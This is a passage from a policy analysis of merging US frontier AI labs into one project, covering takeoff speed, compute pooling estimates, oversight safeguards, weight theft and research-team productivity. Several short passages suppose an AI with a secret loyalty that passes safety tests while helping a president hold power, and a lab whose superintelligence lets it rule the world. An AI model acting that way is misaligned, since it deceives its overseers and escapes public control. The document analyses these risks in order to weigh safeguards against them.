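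### Why a faster takeoff raises the stakes

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If AI speeds up progress to five times today's rate, and the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest American competitor, that lead equals progress that would take ten months today.

Suppose that the companies merge and that pooling doubles the speed again, as it would with k = 4 and λ = 0.5. The nearest competitor is now in China, seven months behind if Finke's estimate of the current gap still holds. After seven months at the faster pace, the merged project is 70 months of ordinary progress ahead. That is almost six years, a little less than the time since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

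In this example, the gap grows sevenfold. Losing the nearby American competitor multiplies it by 3.5, and faster progress doubles it. A merger would therefore concentrate power even if it didn't speed up research, but the danger is greatest if supporters of a national project are right that it would.

If AI progress sped up, elections, court cases and new laws would still take as long as they do now, so other institutions would have less chance to respond to each advance. If progress stayed near today's pace, a project with a seven-month lead would be only about as far ahead as AI now advances in seven months, and rivals could catch up or legislatures could pass laws before the lead grew large.

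A merger that slowed the United States down could spread power more widely. In a footnote to the forum version of the Forethought paper, Hadshar and Davidson describe a case in which separate American companies would have left China far behind, but a slower merged project leaves China strong enough to counterbalance the United States. They give this possibility little weight because it depends on so many things going a particular way.

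### Could the first project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes what would happen if nobody restrained the first project to build AGI. The project would have to decide whose instructions its AI should ultimately follow, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. If the intelligence explosion were large enough, AGI would soon become superintelligence. The board would then command systems that might be able to automate almost the entire economy, rapidly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to, so it would in effect be a world government.

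According to the note, a private company is the least likely to reach that position. The company's own government would start with much more military power, could monitor the company and could take it over. No one at home would have that kind of power over a government project, but foreign governments could still threaten war, or refuse to supply parts needed for making chips, until they got a copy of the model. An international coalition would be harder to threaten, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

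Even so, the note favours a coalition. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, whereas a national project could become autocratic along with its government. The members would be democracies. Their voting weights would be fixed so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The coalition would start under a temporary agreement, as Intelsat did, and members would negotiate a permanent one with help from AI. Non-member countries would get benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the model or attack the project.

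A coalition of this kind is therefore more likely than a company to rule the world, but less likely to rule it as a dictatorship. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if some project is likely to become that powerful anyway.

The note's case for including only democracies is uneven. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strongman or the army, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is a gain of only one. By that measure, replacing one dictator with ten would matter as much as extending the vote from 10% of humanity to everyone.

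The note's conclusions are tentative, and it does not claim that such a project would be best overall. Hadshar and Davidson have a similar fear but favour several developers because they do not think a decisive advantage is inevitable. They would have the leading developer accept outside oversight, sell cheap access to models near the frontier, and sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

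The rule about weights would suit a fast takeoff because it limits the gap in capability rather than the gap in time. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 10.2-fold a year, so a model with a tenth of the leading model's effective compute is about a year old. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be about five weeks old. A tenfold gap would still be substantial, since Davidson's best guess was that the whole takeoff would take a 10,000-fold increase, or four tenfold steps.

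### What would enforce the safeguards?

A single project could have rules that imitate some effects of competition. Hadshar and Davidson suggest several but say they have not seen plans that are "nearly robust enough". If a rule required a monopoly to keep selling good models, a powerful enough monopoly might change the rule or ignore it, whereas a company with competitors would lose customers if it stopped selling them.

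If a consolidated project licensed its models, many companies could adapt them and compete to sell them. This would lower prices, and the companies would protest if the project cut them off. But they would have no other supplier, and they might never learn that the project was holding back better models. A law could entitle them to every new model, but its effectiveness would depend on how well inspectors could check what the project had trained.

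The law could bar a consolidated project from making money, paying for advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Courts can enforce such rules against an ordinary agency. A ban on making money would leave the project dependent on Congress, which could refuse to fund it. However, a six-month takeoff could begin and end between two annual budgets, and by then the project would already have its chips. A lobbying ban would do little if officials relied on the project's AI for advice and that AI had a secret loyalty.

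**Independent audits.** Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that an act of Congress would empower to block the AGI project's decisions. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members to that board, the Senate must confirm them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The proposed board would have as much access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risks, and staff could dispute decisions anonymously through a representative.

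An act of Congress would be harder to undo than a promise by the project's managers. But Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to questions of technical safety as far as possible, and an AI that faithfully helped a president hold on to power might pass every safety test. The president would also choose the board's members, although the Senate could reject them.

The board would need experts who understood frontier AI but did not work for the project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the project might have drafted many or even most of the companies' staff, and suggests looking to independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Those groups could keep their skills up to date only if the project let them work with its latest models.

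**A project confined to pre-training.** Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, when the model learns from enormous amounts of data. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the project could do only pre-training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The project would have no products or customers of its own, so it would have fewer ways to turn its technical lead into money and influence.

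This is the most promising safeguard because it divides the work between organisations. But the project would still get each new model first, and adapting a model for a forbidden purpose might take little compute compared with training it. If the project could also use AI to do its research, it would keep the ability that matters most during a takeoff. A stricter version could leave the companies with most of the chips for running AI, so that the project could not assemble a huge AI workforce in secret. That would reduce the pooling factor and remove much of the speed that a merger is supposed to provide.

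Physical control of a project's hardware would constrain it more strongly than a rule would. Under MacAskill's international plan, each founding country might own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. A purely national project has no obvious equivalent, unless Congress or the courts controlled some of its hardware.

### Is private power any better?

Keeping several projects would still leave a few companies with a great deal of power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that a few companies dominate the market because developing a frontier model requires so much money, computing power, data and skilled labour. It also warns that a problem with one widely used model could affect finance, health care and other critical services at once.

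In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the companies' owners cannot be trusted with a technology they themselves call dangerous. Some AI researchers warn that it could kill everyone, and the public cannot see inside the companies to judge whether the warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. In a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and says he wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensation.

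The companies' history supports some of this distrust. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what companies such as Google and Meta would do with AI, and promised to develop it for humanity's benefit. Schneier and Sanders think market incentives then made both companies behave much like the corporations their founders had feared. If so, adding competitors does not necessarily add developers with different motives.

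These are good reasons to want more public control, but public control does not require a merger. The government could own the companies and keep them separate. Peter Dorman's Jacobin article *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes placing AI under purpose trusts, which would put public purposes ahead of profit. Different trusts could have different priorities and approaches. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) likewise treats a mixture of open-source, public and private developers as a check on power. It also proposes central oversight bodies that could demand evidence, but warns that too much centralisation creates a single point of failure if the central authority makes a mistake.

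Public ownership has dangers even without a merger. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that a government with shares in AI companies would have an incentive to remove regulations that reduced their profits. *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, said the plan would make George Orwell blush. If the same government controlled all five companies, it might stop them from exposing one another's misconduct, and having five would then do little to limit the concentration of power.

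Separate private companies are not fully independent of the president either. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* reports that in February 2026 the US Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic could at least argue with the government in public, which the managers of a government project would find much harder. But the designation showed that refusing could hurt a company, and when there are several suppliers, the government can look for a more willing one.

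Companies may also seek closer ties with the government. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been privately pitching a government ownership stake to administration officials. Hadshar and Davidson's point about the president therefore applies partly to separate companies too, and merging them would concentrate power less than it would if they were fully independent.

### Theft and misaligned AI

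A single project could be easier to protect. It would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and better access to the government's own protection. If a single project had a 10% chance of having its weights stolen, five companies would each need a chance of about 2% to be as safe overall, assuming the risks were independent.

Hadshar and Davidson agree that a merged project's weights would probably be harder to steal. But they expect the project to attract earlier and more determined attacks, and a much larger project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. They think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has some of the best hackers and would have an even stronger motive. They also think the government could secure several companies by helping them or requiring them to meet high standards. They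 admit they are not security experts, and list this among the main ways they could be wrong.

Security can also conflict with accountability. The secrecy that keeps out spies makes it harder for journalists, legislators and outside researchers to discover abuse. Strictly compartmentalizing the work would make this worse, because few people inside the project would see enough of it to notice a secret loyalty. Conversely, selling competitors the weights of older models would limit the leader's power but give thieves more places to steal them from.

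More projects also mean more chances to build a dangerous AI. A reader raised this objection in the online discussion of the Forethought paper, comparing each new system to a draw from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. If each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of building a catastrophically misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does is 41%. The reader argued that destroying is easier than defending, so an aligned AI built a few months earlier might not save anyone.

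Davidson replied that one good project could also help all the others. It might find and share a way of aligning AI, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous. If each of five projects has a 40% chance of solving alignment, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable research to competitors, and said they had shared little directly useful safety work so far. Both calculations also overstate the difference extra projects make, because companies with such similar methods are likely to succeed or fail together.

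Davidson thinks that for the next few years the benefit of having one good project among several outweighs the danger of having one bad one. He accepts that this could reverse once AI is superhuman and can design world-ending weapons. The safety case for a single project would then be strongest late in a takeoff, when the gap between that project and everyone else would also be largest.

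## How much research compute a merger would actually add

Supporters and opponents of a merger both tend to assume it would give one project far more computing power than any company has today. The size of the increase depends on which chips the project could take and how many it could use for research. Earlier examples used an illustrative pooling factor (k) of 4. Newer data on who uses the world's AI chips allow a better estimate, at least for compute.

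### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025, including chips they rent:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
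| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's figure is among the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 GW of power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud bills gives nearly the same number, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to its AI lab.

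Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That was probably less than half of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install, so probably only 12–16 million were running. The world's other AI chips are used to select the posts and advertisements people see, run smaller companies' models, generate images and video, and do research in fields such as biology and robotics.

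### Three possible mergers

**The top American labs.** If the five developers merged, they would have 6.1/1.74 ≈ 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. This is a little below the four- to fivefold increase that Berg and Ho estimated in 2025. Errors in the estimates do not change the result much. If DeepMind's true figure is at the top of its range, DeepMind is the leader and k is 2.8. Even if all five were equal, k would be only 5.

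**All American compute.** Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. If these companies also owned 71% of working chips, a government that requisitioned those chips, along with SpaceX's Colossus data centres in Memphis, would have 9.1–11.9 million H100-equivalents. That gives a k of 5.2–6.8. The true total is somewhat higher, because this leaves out CoreWeave and other cloud companies. But some of the chips are abroad, where an American order would be harder to enforce.

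An international project that pooled all 12–16 million working chips would have a k of 6.9–9.2. Without China, whose share the AI Futures Project put at about 12%, k would be 6.1–8.1. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not count chips smuggled into China, so China's real contribution could be larger. The worldwide pool would still be only about a third larger than the American one, so a project that already had the American chips would gain far less compute by adding other members than those members would gain by joining.

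### The forecast made for *AI 2027*

These figures describe the end of 2025, and the shares have been changing. In *Compute Forecast*, written for the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The leading company's share would rise from 5–10% to 15–20%, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

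Growth has so far been faster than that. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's tripled in 2025. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, and chips keep getting about a third more efficient each year, it would have about 19 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Dean's range. But the rest of the world has been buying more chips too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world total would be about 137 million, and OpenAI's share would be 14%, just below the forecast.

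For illustration, Dean assumed that OpenAI would lead with 20% of the world's compute, followed by Google's AGI effort with 16%, xAI with 12%, Anthropic with 11% and Meta's AGI effort with 6%. Merging all five would give a k of 65/20, or about 3.3, which is close to today's figure. Pooling all the world's compute would give a k of only 5, because the leader would already have a larger share of it than the leader has today.

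Broad pools therefore add less the later they form. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than everyone else, and have about 80% within five years. If they split that equally, even pooling all the world's compute would only multiply either company's compute by 2.5.

Companies can also rent each other's chips without merging. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of Colossus 2. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Google has agreed to rent another 110,000 of SpaceX's chips. If a leader can rent its competitors' chips, a merger adds only the chips they refuse to rent out.

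### Chips that serve customers

Developers use only part of their compute for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, which left about 0.9 million H100-equivalents for research and training. DeepMind may have used about a million, judging by Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, though Epoch AI considers this weak evidence. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about $6.8 billion for cloud compute. That suggests Anthropic used 60% of its chips, or 0.7 million, for research.

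There are no comparable figures for Meta or SpaceXAI. If they also used half of their chips for research, the five labs together had about 3.4 million research chips. DeepMind would then be the leader, and a merger would multiply its research compute by 3.4 and OpenAI's by 3.8. So k is about the same whether or not it includes the chips that serve customers, because the leader has customers too.

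A merged project could nearly double its research compute by shutting down its products, but so could a single company, and either would lose a lot of money. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini.

Customers matter much more if a government requisitions all American compute. Between 3.0 and 5.8 million of those H100-equivalents were outside the five labs, and almost all of them were already in use. Google uses about half of its AI compute for its cloud business, which includes some of DeepMind's work for corporate customers. Meta probably uses about half of its AI compute to recommend posts and advertisements. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI does not control and Epoch AI leaves out of OpenAI's total.

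The government could take chips from advertising without endangering anyone, though it would hurt the businesses that pay for new data centres. Taking them from cloud customers could interrupt services that companies and public agencies rely on. The estimates below assume that the project could switch half of the chips outside the five labs to research and would not take the chips that serve the labs' own customers. They use DeepMind's million as the leader's research compute.

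| Who merges | k for all compute | k for research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Five American labs | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| All American compute | 5.2–6.8 | about 5–6 |
| International pool without China | 6.1–8.1 | about 6–7 |
| International pool with China | 6.9–9.2 | about 6–8 |

The assumption that half of the chips could move is a guess. If the US government moved none of them, its k would be 3.4, the same as for merging the labs. If it moved all of them, k would be between 6.4 and 9.2.

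### Chips of different designs

A merged project would inherit several kinds of chip. OpenAI and SpaceXAI mostly use Nvidia chips. About three quarters of Google's AI compute comes from its own chips, called TPUs. Amazon's Trainium chips probably make up about half of Anthropic's capacity, and Meta has both Nvidia and AMD chips.

Measuring these chips in H100-equivalents makes them look more interchangeable than they are. The unit compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, but Epoch AI notes that chip designs have different strengths and weaknesses. For example, a chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory may be good for training but poor for running a finished model.

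Software can assign each job to a suitable chip. Anthropic already does this across Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, with a system that took "years of significant investment" to build, according to its stock-market prospectus. A merged project that included Anthropic would get this system immediately, but the other labs would still have to adapt their code to it.

Mixing chip designs within one training run is harder, since all the chips have to stay synchronized. If the merged project's largest run could use only Nvidia chips, OpenAI and SpaceXAI would together supply about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Meta would supply perhaps 0.8 million, if its lab has the same mix of chips as the rest of the company. The total would be only 1.8 times what OpenAI has. Anthropic and DeepMind would add some Nvidia chips, so k for the largest run might be about 2.

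### Which work needs chips in one place

Distance between sites is also mainly a problem for large training runs. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to adjust the model. They then have to combine their results before any of them can start the next batch. Sites connected by ordinary internet links would spend nearly all their time waiting for each other's results.

Dedicated cables could solve this. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process. A signal needs only 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network, so the main difficulty is the amount of data to be sent. To exchange results within a quarter of a second, neighbouring sites would need a connection with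 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

The whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Training over it would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Nvidia has already trained a model this way on a smaller scale, across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

The 23 sites in this plan are hypothetical, so their builders could choose locations and hardware to suit the network. A merged project would instead inherit sites that competitors chose for other reasons. It would need permits to lay fibre across several states, and each new link could fail during a run. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large single sites when they can get enough power for them.

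Until the project had laid its cables, the largest run would have to fit on one site or a few that were already connected. The largest single site in the world is Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), and its owner, SpaceX, already has an AI lab. A merger would therefore not enlarge the largest possible single-site run, though it might put better researchers in charge of it.

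Most research does not need so many chips in one place. Each small experiment fits in one data centre, so developers can run many of them at different sites. They can also spread out the production of synthetic training data and much of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The practice attempts can run at any site that regularly receives the updated model.

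AI systems doing research could be just as spread out. Dean calculated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would fit on a single specialised chip of the kind he expected in 2027, or on about ten if the developer wanted it to run much faster. Each group of chips could run its own copies, and the copies would only need to exchange messages and results.

This kind of work already seems to use most research compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of the money that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on research compute. Dean guessed that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024 and 4% for experiments, though the figure for experiments is probably too low. Dean expected the leading company to use 35% of its compute for experiments, 22% for synthetic data and 6% for running AI researchers by the end of 2027. Pre-training, the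 stage that depends most on tightly linked chips, would take 1%. Dean called this breakdown a best guess, but if it is even roughly right, the distance between data centers would barely reduce a merged project's research compute.

One exception is testing whether an idea works at the scale of the largest models. If small experiments cannot show this, researchers will need large groups of linked chips much more often, and k for research will be closer to the largest run's k of about 2.

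### Waiting that more chips do not remove

A model trains on one batch of text at a time, and each update builds on the one before, so the updates have to happen in order. Developers can use more chips by making the batches larger, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, adding more text to each batch helps very little. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, a model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes about 1.8 million sequential updates.

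With ten times as many chips, the arithmetic for this run might take 10 days instead of 100. But if the sites still needed a quarter of a second to exchange results after each batch, the exchanges would take about five days in total, as before. The run would be only seven times as fast, unless the sites could exchange results while working on the next batch.

These delays would be less of a problem for a project that used its extra chips to train a larger model. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the delays would limit training runs to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. Even the lower figure is 15 times the size of the run Berg and Ho imagined for a national project.

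Test runs are probably a more immediate constraint. Before a large run, developers train smaller models to choose settings and find faults, and they need the results of one round to plan the next. Suppose a project needs three month-long rounds, followed by a 100-day run. With four times as many chips, it could try four times as many settings in each round and perhaps finish the final run in 25 days. But if each round still took a month, the project would take nearly four months instead of just over six. In a takeoff model, this waiting lowers λ, not k.

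### A range for k

A k of 3 to 4 for research compute seems reasonable for a merger of the five American labs. A government that took all American compute might reach 4 to 7, depending on how many other users it was willing to cut off. An international pool might reach 5 to 8. These estimates are for a project that has had time to make its software work on every kind of chip. In the first months, k would be lower, especially for large training runs.

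The greatest uncertainty is how many chips a government would take from uses outside the labs, such as advertising and cloud services. In the American case, that choice alone could raise k from 3.4 to about 9, while uncertainty about DeepMind's compute only changes k for a merger of the labs from 2.8 to 3.5. With λ = 0.5, research would be about 1.6 times as fast at k = 9 as at k = 3.4.

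## Whether concentrating top researchers speeds discovery

A merger of the five American labs would give the leader several times as many researchers, as well as more chips. A chip's output is roughly the same whoever owns it, but researchers can become more or less productive when they join a larger group. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of papers, patents and eminent scientists, and some comes from Google and Meta, which have concentrated their AI talent in recent years.

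### The cost of coordination

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, gave the classic argument against large teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone in a group of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members, and a team of 100 has 4,950. If each pair needs to talk for ten minutes a week, each member spends 1.5 hours a week talking in the smaller team and 16.5 hours in the larger one. In a team of 241, each member would spend a full 40-hour week talking.

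Merging five labs of 200 researchers into one lab of 1,000 would increase the number of pairs of people who have to communicate. If researchers work in teams of ten and only team leaders talk to people outside their team, the number of pairs rises from 5,450 to 9,450, an increase of 73%. It would rise from 99,500 to 499,500 if everyone talked to everyone else in their lab, but no lab works this way. The extra work falls on the team leaders, who would each have 99 other leaders to talk to instead of 19. Another layer of management would reduce that load, but results would take longer to reach the people who need them.

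Brooks also warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers. Researchers from a rival AI lab would need less training than most, though they would still have to learn unfamiliar code. The delay from training is temporary, but the need to coordinate more people continues to slow work, which is partly why modellers set λ below 1.

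### Do large teams have fewer new ideas?

Large teams may also do a different kind of research. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, examined 65 million papers, patents and software products. They scored each one by how later work cited it. If later papers cite a paper without citing the research it built on, the paper seems to have replaced that research, and it counts as disruptive. If they cite both, it counts as developmental. The score is

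D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

where A is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B the number that also cite at least one of its references, and C the number that cite only its references. A paper with A = 30, B = 10 and C = 60 scores 0.2. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

Scores fell as teams grew. Groups of up to three people introduced new ideas more often, while larger groups tended to develop recent, popular ones. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), Wu and colleagues attributed this to differences in risk tolerance. If AI research works the same way, a merged project might improve today's language models quickly but be slow to find their replacements.

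Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the result comes mostly from how the score is calculated. Large teams list more references, so later papers are more likely to cite at least one of them, which lowers the score even if the paper is just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, larger teams scored higher. Larger teams also scored higher on a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Huang and Xie also report that Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades.

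Lin, Yang and Wu, one of whom was among the original researchers, replied within weeks. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), they object that the new measure makes nearly all important work look disruptive. If 1,000 papers cite a famous paper and only 200 cite one of its references, at most 200 can cite both, so the score for that pair cannot be lower than (800 − 200)/1,000 = 0.6. Famous papers have many obscure references, which raise their average score. For example, one Nobel-winning paper reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of very cold matter, from sodium, soon after another group had made one from rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the original measure and +0.61 on the new one.

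Lin and colleagues are probably right about the new measure, since 106 of the 107 Nobel-winning papers that count as developmental on the original measure score positive on the new one. They also compared papers with equal numbers of references, from a set of 9.4 million, and found that multi-author teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work. But this test covers only the most developmental 5% of papers, so it does not show that large teams produce fewer highly disruptive ones.

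Even the original finding is weak evidence about the effects of a merger, because it concerns the number of authors on a paper, not the size of their employer. A lab with 1,000 researchers can let three of them work on their own. Developmental work also isn't necessarily slow or unimportant. Nobel-winning papers are three to six times as common among strongly developmental papers as expected by chance.

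### Neighbours and co-authors

A merger might also help by bringing good researchers close together. Enrico Moretti reported in 2021 that American inventors produced more patents when they worked in cities with more inventors in their field. The study used patents filed between 1971 and 2007 and adjusted for differences between individual inventors. Its main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, so a cluster twice as large is associated with about 5% more patents per inventor, and one five times as large with about 11% more.

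Even this small effect may not be real. Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, identified major problems in two of Moretti's checks on whether clusters cause the extra patents. One check followed inventors who moved between cities but didn't use the resulting change in cluster size. The other used changes in the number of inventors in other cities, but a coding error subtracted one city's figures from another's. After corrections, neither check found a statistically significant effect. The corrected check on movers could have missed a real effect because the data misclassify some moves. The American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's paper, published Wiebe's comment in July 2026.

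A merger would do little to create a cluster, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many of Google's AI researchers are already in or near San Francisco, and Moretti's clusters included inventors at competing firms. Moving the merged project's researchers to a remote secure site would keep them together but separate them from everyone else in the field.

The Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics in 1933 provides a better test. Good scientists usually choose good departments, which makes it hard to tell whether colleagues matter, but the dismissals had nothing to do with how productive the remaining scientists were. The government dismissed 15% of Germany's academic physicists, whose work had drawn 64% of the citations, according to a summary of Fabian Waldinger's paper *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. If brilliant colleagues make scientists more productive,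 the productivity of those who stayed should have fallen most in the departments with the greatest losses. Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) tracked physicists, chemists and mathematicians at every German university from 1925 to 1938 and found no such effect, even after the loss of very eminent scientists.

Co-authors mattered much more than colleagues in the same department. An earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors. It also found that PhD students did better in departments with better professors, presumably because the students did not yet have contacts elsewhere.

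Departments did lose the work of the people who left. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. Only the loss of scientists had a lasting effect. AI labs depend on chips far more than most of those departments depended on buildings, so the ratio would not apply to a merger.

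Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found that after an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how similar a co-author's topics were to the scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the fields of 452 star life scientists who died early. The stars' collaborators published far fewer articles in those fields afterwards, but other scientists published 8.6% more. Many of these other scientists were new to the field, and their articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The researchers found that intellectual, social and resource barriers had made it harder for outsiders to enter.

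Moretti originally found that nearby colleagues matter, while Waldinger found that they do not. Modern inventors and interwar professors may differ, but Wiebe's corrections to Moretti's result remove most of the conflict. The deaths of star researchers seem to have opposite effects because some studies follow collaborators, who lose a partner, and others follow outsiders, for whom the star was an obstacle. On this evidence, a merger would make researchers more productive mainly by creating new collaborations. It could also let a few eminent people control most of the field's chips, and researchers they turned down could no longer take their ideas to a competitor.

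### Google's merger

Google owned two leading AI labs until April 2023, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. They trained separate language models and did not always benefit from each other's discoveries in time. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that most large models had learned from too little text for their size. A week later Brain published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and had trained on 780 billion tokens. By DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, Brain would have made better use of the same compute by training a model a quarter of the size on nearly four times as much text, and a single lab might have done so.

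OpenAI was clearly ahead when Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind under Demis Hassabis in 2023. The merged lab announced its first Gemini models that December. The largest, Gemini Ultra, was roughly level with GPT-4. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Google reported 90.0% for Ultra and 87.3% for GPT-4 when each combined 32 attempts at a question. With a simpler method, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Ultra 83.7%. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Google was still more than a year behind. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between anonymous answers, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same that November.

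Google went from trailing to leading in about two years, but much else changed in that time. ChatGPT's success had made language models an urgent priority for the whole company, and by 2025 Google had far more chips. In 2024 it also made a deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Anthropic also reached the frontier in these years, without merging with another company.

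Google's merger was also easier than a merger of competitors would be, because the two labs already had the same owner and used the same kind of chip. Even so, the merged lab took eight months to announce a model that roughly matched GPT-4.

### Meta's superintelligence lab

Meta tried to buy talent instead. Its Llama 3.1 had been close to the frontier in July 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. An experimental version tuned for conversation came second on LMArena, while the version Meta released ranked around thirtieth. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. It then recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other competitors, reportedly offering a few more than $100 million each.

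The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It was far better than Llama 4 but behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta had not overtaken them by late 2026. Llama 4 was unusually weak for Meta, so comparing the two models exaggerates the lab's progress. Muse Spark mostly restored the position Meta had held relative to its competitors with Llama 3.1.

Hardware spending is also a serious confounder here. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and the new lab had access to many of the chips this money bought. The recruits also brought knowledge of what had worked at their former employers. A merger would provide the same kind of knowledge, but Meta's hiring shows that a rich company can get some of it without merging.

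Neither case can show how much speed came from concentrating researchers, but Meta's case suggests that hiring many of the best people is not enough to take the lead within a year, even with plenty of chips.

### When agents do much of the work

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that AI agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*).

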